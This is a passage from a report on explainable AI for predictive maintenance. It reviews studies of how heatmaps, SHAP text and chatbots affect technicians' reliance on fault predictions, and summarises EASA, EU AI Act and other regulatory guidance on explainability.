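The closest industrial evidence comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers each judge 200 product images for defects, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless product and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Both groups received the same scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

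The researchers ran a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rate on images with a defect or lesion and the success rate on images without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
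| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on the model among the factory workers, without slowing them down. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. Workers who saw the heatmap did slightly better than the model.

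The radiologists also became more accurate, but for a different reason. They followed more of the correct predictions and overruled fewer of the wrong ones, which suggests that the heatmaps made them more willing to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. This helped in the experiment because the model was usually right, but it would be harmful with a maintenance model whose alarms are mostly false.

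The difference between the two groups probably depends on how easily people can check the highlighted area. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with a photograph of a faultless product. A shadow on an X-ray is more ambiguous. Maintenance may be closer to radiology, because a technician who sees a high score for vibration often can't see the bearing without opening the machine. But a technician can often order another measurement before deciding, whereas the factory workers took about five seconds per image.

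Other experiments suggest that explanations don't always help. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on feature importance among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced technicians.

### Why a plausible explanation can make a wrong alarm more convincing

A hypothetical pump has debris in its oil and a broken vibration sensor that wrongly reads high. The invented model from earlier gives it a score of 42%, of which SHAP attributes 25 points to vibration and 15 to debris. These attributions match the familiar pattern of a worn bearing, which shakes and sheds metal. With the true vibration reading, the score would have been only 2%. The explanation describes the calculation correctly, but it relies on the same false reading as the alarm and adds no new evidence about the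 pump.

Whether a plausible explanation should raise a technician's confidence depends on how often false alarms have one too. For illustration, let 40% of alarms be correct, and let 90% of the correct alarms and 80% of the false ones come with an explanation that makes engineering sense. After seeing such an explanation, the chance that the alarm is correct is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 43%

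The explanation has raised the chance that the alarm is real by only three percentage points. If only 20% of false alarms had a sensible explanation, the chance would rise to 75%. A technician can't tell from one alarm how often false alarms have sensible explanations. The plant could find out by having engineers rate the explanations of past alarms without knowing which alarms were false.

"Cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a problem before accepting an answer, may also help. The review lists it among the measures that improved reliance. In a workshop, staff could write down which part they suspect from the raw trends before opening the explanation. This would take extra time on every alarm, so it suits expensive decisions better than routine ones.

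### Turning SHAP plots into sentences

Many maintenance staff have never learned to read a SHAP plot. Amin, Brown and colleagues wrote software that turns SHAP plots into text for nuclear plant staff, described in *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI) to Support Deployment* (2022). For a single prediction, the software lists the most important inputs, labels each value high or low relative to the average in the data, and states whether the value pushed the prediction up or down. For the whole model, it ranks the inputs by their summed SHAP values. It can also count how many high or low values raised or lowered the output.

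The researchers tried the software on three models. One predicts the power output of a gas-turbine plant from the weather and the exhaust vacuum. The other two use data from a nuclear power station to predict vibration in the gearbox of a boiler feed pump and wear in the thrust bearings of feedwater pumps. According to the text in the gas-turbine example, a temperature of 11.37 is low and raises the predicted power.

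Amin and colleagues conclude that the sentences are easier to understand than the plots, but they didn't test either on plant staff. The case studies show that the software can produce text, but they don't show that anyone understands the text better than the plots or makes better decisions with it. For both sets of nuclear data, the most suitable model was a linear regression, which engineers could have read directly as a short formula.

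One of the generated explanations is clearly written but hides a problem. In the gearbox example, the text describes the current vibration as low and as raising the predicted vibration. But the summary of the same linear model shows that higher current vibration raises the prediction, so a below-average value should lower it. The software may have called the reading low relative to one average while SHAP used another as its baseline. An engineer with the formula could check this in a minute, but someone reading only the explanation couldn't notice it.

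### Putting an alarm in context

An alarm from an outlier detector means only that the readings are unusual, and the operator has to decide whether they indicate a fault. Kozielski (2023), in *Contextual Explanations for Decision Support in Predictive Maintenance*, tried to make that decision easier for operators of a coal crusher at a power plant. Two sensors on opposite sides of the crusher's shaft measured vibration and temperature. The data covered 717 eight-hour shifts and ended with the second of two failures.

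The display starts with an ordinary SHAP ranking for the current alarm and adds two kinds of context:

- The local context is a heatmap of the SHAP values for this alarm and the five before it. If the alarms have a common cause, their explanations should be similar.
- The global context plots how important one input has been in every alarm since the model entered service. A lasting change may mean that the machine's condition has changed.

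"Global" has an unusual meaning here, since the plot covers only past alarms and leaves out every shift that the model classified as normal.

Kozielski examined three alarms: a false one about four weeks after training, and the last one before each of the two failures. The SHAP ranking alone couldn't distinguish the false alarm from the others. Neither could the local context, because each alarm's explanation was consistent with those of the alarms before it. The global context, however, showed no clear trend for the false alarm but a marked change in the most important inputs before both failures.

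This is a promising result for combining one alarm's explanation with a longer history, but it rests on three alarms that the researcher selected and interpreted knowing the failure dates. The false alarm also came early, when there were few earlier alarms to show a trend. No operators took part, so it is unknown whether someone on shift would read the plots the same way.

The context was less helpful when the detector used 90 statistics calculated from the readings instead of six simple averages. Kozielski added up the SHAP values for each original reading, but the rankings still varied from one alarm to the next. He proposes showing explanations from the simpler detector, which also flagged almost 73% of the complex detector's alarms before the first failure. These explanations would be easier for operators to read, but they would explain a different model from the one that raised the alarm.

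### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot lets staff ask for the information they need instead of searching for it on a dashboard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo et al., 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Both tools gave access to the same simulated machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. Each participant used one of them for three tasks of increasing complexity, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

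| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Participants found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall, and the chatbot was clearly faster only in the easiest task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

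The study measured intended reliance by asking participants how likely they would be to act solely on the information they had received. The two groups gave similar answers, but those who had used the chatbot said they were more willing than the other group to act after checking the information with another analytical tool. The researchers didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, so the results can't show whether it caused over-reliance.

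The experiment also didn't involve explanations of fault predictions. If the pattern holds for them, a chatbot would suit a quick local question, such as which reading set off an alarm. A dashboard would be better for comparing many machines or seeing how a model behaves across a fleet, because the information stays on the screen.

Chatbots can also give fluent explanations of the wrong thing. Walker and colleagues asked a language model what a "CWS" is in a nuclear plant. The correct answer was the circulating water system. Without background material, the model described a condensate water system. After the researchers gave it a misleading example, it described a criticality warning system and listed its components. An experienced operator would spot either mistake, but might miss one in an equally fluent explanation of why a model had raised an alarm.

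### An experiment to compare local and global explanations

None of these studies directly compares local, global and combined explanations. The experiments that Idaho National Laboratory has proposed wouldn't either. One would compare maintenance decisions with and without the model's diagnosis. Another would compare trust in the diagnosis when it is shown alone, with sensor signals, and with both signals and explanations.

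A direct comparison of local and global explanations would need four groups of working technicians, all given the same readings, predictions and accuracy figures for the model. One group would get no explanation, one would get a local explanation of each prediction, one would get a global explanation of the model, and one would get both. Without the shared accuracy figures, the global explanation might help only because technicians learn from it how often the model is wrong.

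The cases should come from real machines whose condition was later confirmed by inspection. They should include false alarms, faults that raised no alarm, and correct alarms for which the highest-scoring input belongs to the wrong part. Technicians would record a first judgement, see the model's output and then make a final decision. Researchers would score whether the technicians found the right part and whether they were right to stop the machine or keep it running, and would calculate both reliance rates. They would ask about trust afterwards and report the answers separately.

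Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. First, some cases could show a local explanation taken from a different alarm. If technicians accepted predictions just as often with these mismatched explanations, the content of the explanation would not be what convinced them. Second, a further group could see the model's output immediately, as plant staff normally do, because judging a case before seeing the output can itself reduce over-reliance.

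Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing studies of maintenance staff. If an explanation raised the share of correctly identified parts from 70% to 80%, detecting the difference between two groups with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

independent judgements per group. Twenty judgements by the same technician aren't independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 840 judgements. That means 42 technicians in each group, or about 170 in the four main groups.

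Researchers could reduce the number of technicians a study needs by having each one work with local explanations in some cases and without them in others. They couldn't do the same with global explanations, because a technician who has learned what the model relies on would still know it in the cases without an explanation. A single plant is unlikely to have enough technicians, so several operators would probably have to share their staff and their records of past alarms.

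## What do safety regulators ask for?

Regulators want explanations of single predictions, but these aren't their top priority. The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops aviation safety rules for the EU. It expects a company to show that its model works before explaining it. Developers, authorities and accident investigators then need explanations suited to their own work. Maintenance engineers need an explanation of the alarm and some general knowledge of the system behind it. As of September 2026, all of this was still guidance or proposed rules.

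### Explaining the model or one of its outputs

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them in any area of aviation the agency regulates. Two of its example applications come from maintenance. One controls corrosion by basing inspections on how the aircraft has been used, and the other finds damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images.

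EASA's guidance distinguishes item-level explanations, which cover the software or hardware item that contains the model, from output-level explanations, which cover a single result. EASA also calls item-level explanations global and output-level explanations local or "post hoc". Researchers, however, use "post hoc" for any explanation computed after training, including a SHAP ranking for a whole fleet, which is global in EASA's terms.

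EASA intends item-level explanations for people who develop a model, approve it or examine what it did in service. It thinks output-level explanations could help everyone, including end users, because they can be simpler and easier to follow without expertise in machine learning.

EASA places maintenance staff in both audiences. It lists them with safety investigators among the people who analyse what an AI system did in operation, but it also counts the maintenance engineer as an end user. An engineer who troubleshoots a cockpit system after it has misjudged a runway is investigating the AI. The same engineer may need only a short explanation of the alarm when using a fault predictor to plan an inspection.

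The two audiences also want explanations for different reasons. During development and after an incident, people need to find biases and parts of the input space where the model performs poorly, and to understand how its inputs affect its output. End users need to understand the system's decisions, anticipate its behaviour and develop trust in it. Anticipating its behaviour takes more than explanations of past alarms, because a technician who knows why a pump scored 42% yesterday may still be unable to predict how the model will score a different combination of readings.

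### Nine objectives for developers and investigators

EASA considers explanation impractical without confidence in a model's performance. The company gains that confidence through a process EASA calls "learning assurance", in which it checks that its data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model works on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. Tests on unseen bearings, which exposed the shortcuts described earlier, would be part of this process.

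EASA acknowledges that a neural network may still be hard to understand after learning assurance, so Issue 02 adds nine objectives for explanation during development and after operation. The table shows how they apply to the invented pump model, score = 2 + 10V + 4T + 30VD.

| Objective | What the company should do | Example for the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developer, safety assessor, investigator |
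| EXP-02 | Establish what each of them needs | The assessor needs to know when debris affects the score |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods for explaining the model, its outputs or both | An effect table for vibration and debris, and SHAP for single alarms |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence with each output | A range of 30–55% around a score of 42% |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the conditions the model was designed for | Flag a combination of readings that no pump has shown before |
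| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within their performance limits | Flag any score outside 2–46%, which the formula can't produce |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is high enough | Refer the case to an engineer if the range is too wide |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | Log every flag |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later | Store the readings, scores and staff responses for all 1,000 pumps |

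Only the first three concern explanations as maintenance researchers use the term. The other six require the system to indicate its confidence, monitor itself and keep records.

Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains in the model, and support the absence of unintended behaviour. The last goal covers every input the model may receive, so a company can't meet it by explaining a collection of alarms.

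EASA doesn't require global methods, because EXP-03 allows item-level methods, output-level methods or both. For possible methods, it refers to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. The methods EASA takes from it suit visual tasks like the report's main example, a network that spots other aircraft. They include pictures of what a network's filters respond to, heat maps for a single image, and local approximation, which is the idea behind LIME. EASA calls this material illustrative. A company whose model uses vibration or oil data has to work out for itself which methods are good enough.

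EXP-04 deals with confidence in a prediction, which a local explanation leaves out. In the Scania study, almost all the trucks that the model put in its most urgent class were healthy. A reliable confidence figure would have been more useful to a workshop than a list of the sensors behind each prediction.

EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. The pump with debris in its oil but normal vibration would pass a check on the range of each reading, but a check on the joint distribution would flag it, because no other pump in the fleet has shown that combination. The joint check runs on every input, with or without an alarm, so it can draw attention to missed faults. It can show that the model wasn't trained on such a case, but not that the pump is faulty.

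EASA accepts that these steps may not always open the "black box", and then expects the company to address the remaining risk. For a fault predictor, the company could, for example, keep the existing inspection schedule. The pilots' association ECA takes a stricter view. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

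### Recording data for investigations

EXP-09 is the most detailed of the nine objectives. EASA describes three uses for the recorded data:

- An airline or other operator monitors whether it is using the system safely.
- The company behind the system checks whether it still behaves as expected, for example whether its inputs have drifted away from the original assumptions.
- Official investigators reconstruct the events before an accident or serious incident.

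Recording should start automatically, when the system starts or earlier, and continue as long as it runs. The records should let staff determine when each departure from expected behaviour occurred and how serious it was, reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and follow trends over long periods. Investigators also need to see how the system and its user interacted. On an aircraft, the data for investigators must be stored in memory that can survive a crash. An ordinary recorder is enough for the other two uses.

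A fault predictor that saved data only after alarms would fall short of this. Suppose a pump fails after weeks of scores near 2%. If the plant has kept every input and output, an engineer can compute a local explanation for the last score before the failure. To reproduce a SHAP explanation, the engineer also needs the exact model version and baseline. In systems that keep learning, such as the one for the Porto metro, the version that missed a fault may be gone before anyone investigates, unless someone has saved it.

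The same records can help explain the whole model. EASA wants users to be able to collect data over long periods and process them automatically for statistical studies. A plant could use such an archive to recalculate its fleet-wide SHAP values for any past month, using the same baseline each time, and see when the model began to depend more heavily on one sensor.

The records should also include what the technician saw and did. If a technician dismissed a correct alarm because the display listed the wrong sensor first, the readings and scores alone wouldn't show that. EASA notes that official safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible, but a company's lawyers may want the same data to establish responsibility.

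### What the maintenance engineer needs to know

EASA uses the term operational explainability for explanations that people receive as part of their work with a system. It names flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers as the audience, and proposes five attributes:

- **Understandability:** the explanation is clear, unambiguous and suited to the user's task.
- **Relevance:** the user can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate.
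- **Level of abstraction:** the amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise.
- **Timeliness:** the explanation arrives when it is useful, with more detail on request.
- **Validity:** the explanation is valid for the output it accompanies.

A list of top-ranked sensors meets the standard of relevance for a fault predictor only if an engineer can use it to recognise a wrong alarm as well as to accept a correct one. Studies of whether staff like an explanation don't show whether they can use it this way.

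EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the weight the system gave to each factor, which a local attribution supplies. It might also include the source of the data and the assumptions and context behind the system's training, which concern the model as a whole. A technician who sees that debris contributed 15 points could then also learn that the training data contained only ten pumps with debris.

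EASA also expects end users to learn about the system before using it. It calls this knowledge "latent explainability", because users draw on it later to work out why the system has done something. For a technician, that could mean a training session on how the pump model combines vibration with debris, followed by short explanations of individual alarms at work. Maintenance researchers who reserve global explanations for managers and developers leave out this training for technicians.

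EASA notes that real-time explanations do not help in some urgent situations, and that people under time pressure need brief ones. Engineers have more time for most maintenance decisions than a pilot has in flight, so they can reasonably expect to see the raw trends, the baseline and the model's past accuracy along with the scores.

EASA's advice on trust is less convincing. EASA observes that users may want less detail from a system they trust than from one they don't. That may be what users want, but someone who trusts a model too much may need more reasons to doubt it. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw heatmaps followed the model more often, including when it was wrong. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) itself warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

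Issue 02 suggests ways to meet the objectives for four of the five attributes, but for the fifth, validity, it has only one sentence, which asks the company to ensure that the explanation is valid. Validity is also where maintenance explanations are weakest. For Engine 20 in the turbofan study, three methods produced three different lists of important readings, and EASA's wording gives a company no way to decide which are valid. Deletion tests and comparisons between retrained models would be a reasonable way to start checking validity.

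### When operational explanations aren't required

Whether a system needs to provide operational explanations depends on how much it does. At Level 1A, the lowest level in EASA's Issue 02, the AI supplies information without changing how the user works, and existing display design rules are sufficient. At Level 1B, it helps the user make a decision or choose an action, so it needs to provide explanations. A predictor that adds a clearer trend line to a familiar screen could fall under Level 1A, while one that recommends replacing a valve or grounding an aircraft would be at Level 1B.

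By contrast, EASA expects developers, authorities and investigators to need explanations at every level, and the amount they need depends on how critical the system is to safety. They still need explanations at Level 3B, where the system acts without supervision and there is no end user to receive one. Although these experts may use local explanations too, this is strong evidence that EASA doesn't regard the technician's needs as the main reason for explaining a model.

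Even with good explanations, machine learning is not accepted in every application. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for the most critical functions, down to E. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components with items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Many anomaly detectors learn this way because plants have plenty of data on normal running and few labelled faults. EASA set these limits because experience is limited and there are no mature ways to demonstrate compliance, and it plans to revisit them as experience grows.

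### When staff verify the outputs

Some fault predictors run on the ground as tools for maintenance organisations. Regulators may require such a tool to be qualified, which means formally demonstrating that people can rely on its output. In its conference paper, EASA argues that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation uses outputs for safety-related work without this verification, EASA wants the tool to be qualified, with stricter demands where the risk is greater.

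A predictor that only triggers extra inspections may not qualify for this exemption, because technicians verify only the outputs that raise an alarm. In the fleet of 1,000 pumps, they verify ten outputs but not the other 990, each of which amounts to a prediction that the pump can keep running.

If the plant keeps its scheduled inspections for those 990 pumps, it doesn't rely on the low scores, and a missed fault leaves it no worse off than before it had the predictor. If it uses low scores to postpone inspections, it relies on 990 outputs that nobody has verified, and on EASA's reasoning the tool should be qualified.

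This limits the value of the exemption, since predictive maintenance is meant to replace work at fixed intervals. A plant that keeps every scheduled inspection gets earlier warnings but still pays for the inspections. It could start this way and compare the predictor's low scores with the results of routine inspections for a few years. Those results would be useful evidence if the plant later applied for qualification.

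Opening the pump or measuring the vibration with a separate instrument counts as independent verification of an alarm, but a local explanation doesn't, because it relies on the same readings as the alarm, including any from a broken sensor.

EASA is still developing its position on tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate area of work for 2024–2027, alongside the general rules on AI.

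### What is binding today?

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In June 2026 it released a draft of the next Concept Paper. Neither had replaced Issue 02 by September.

| Document | Date | Status in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules, awaiting EASA's responses to comments |
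| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August |
| Second proposal for rules | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published |

NPA 2025-07 differs from Issue 02 mainly in legal form. EASA now proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, whereas Issue 02 offered only objectives that companies could use to prepare for approval. According to EASA's consultation list, the package also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods the agency recognises in advance as meeting the specifications. Under EASA's terms of reference, this work is based on Issue 02.

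*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September.

A second proposal is to adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal was due in 2026. None of the ten latest consultations EASA had listed by 14 September concerned AI. Maintenance organisations will probably learn more from this proposal than from the first, because general standards do not specify how much evidence a particular kind of fault predictor needs.

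Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit logic or knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The addition of symbolic AI matters for maintenance because some diagnostic systems use rules written by engineers.

Although the Concept Paper is still guidance, companies can't ignore it, because EASA may refer to it when setting conditions for an individual certification project. The safety and security assessments that EASA builds on are also already mandatory in aviation.

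### Does the EU AI Act apply to maintenance software?

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in phases. It imposes its strictest technical requirements on high-risk systems. These requirements may apply to a fault predictor, depending on the industry and on whether the predictor counts as a safety component.

In aviation, the Act's high-risk requirements are meant to apply through the sector's own rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the high-risk requirements. Until EASA completes its rules, there is no firm date for when the requirements will apply to a predictor for aircraft maintenance.

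Other machinery is on a different timetable. The European Commission (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 in a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article by Ståhl and Romani (2026), reports that the package removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. Manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

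Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose emergency brake doesn't engage because its AI fails to detect a person. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Software that automatically stops a pump before it bursts resembles that brake, and is much more likely to count as a safety component than software that suggests a date for the next inspection. Software that extends the time between inspections is harder to classify, because it never acts on the machine, yet an error could leave a dangerous fault in place. Ståhl and Romani warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude even AI-supported braking.

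### Nuclear power, shipping and international standards

Regulators in other industries are at an earlier stage. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, examines the characteristics of AI that impede its adoption and identifies research priorities. It describes AI as relatively immature and is part of a wider plan for regulating and deploying AI in civil nuclear power. A nuclear operator that wants to use a fault predictor should therefore expect questions about the technology itself as well as its explanations.

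In shipping, classification societies set technical standards for vessels and inspect them. Guidance from one such society, Bureau Veritas (2025), covers the quality of training data, the development and operation of models, trustworthiness and risk assessment. It also separates the role of a machine-learning system's provider from that of the organisation that deploys it. This division matters for explanations of fault predictions because the provider may be the only party able to explain the whole model, while the operator has the records of what happened on board.

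The ISO/IEC (2025) international specification on explainability describes methods for meeting the needs of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users. Like EASA, it bases the choice of explanation on who needs it.
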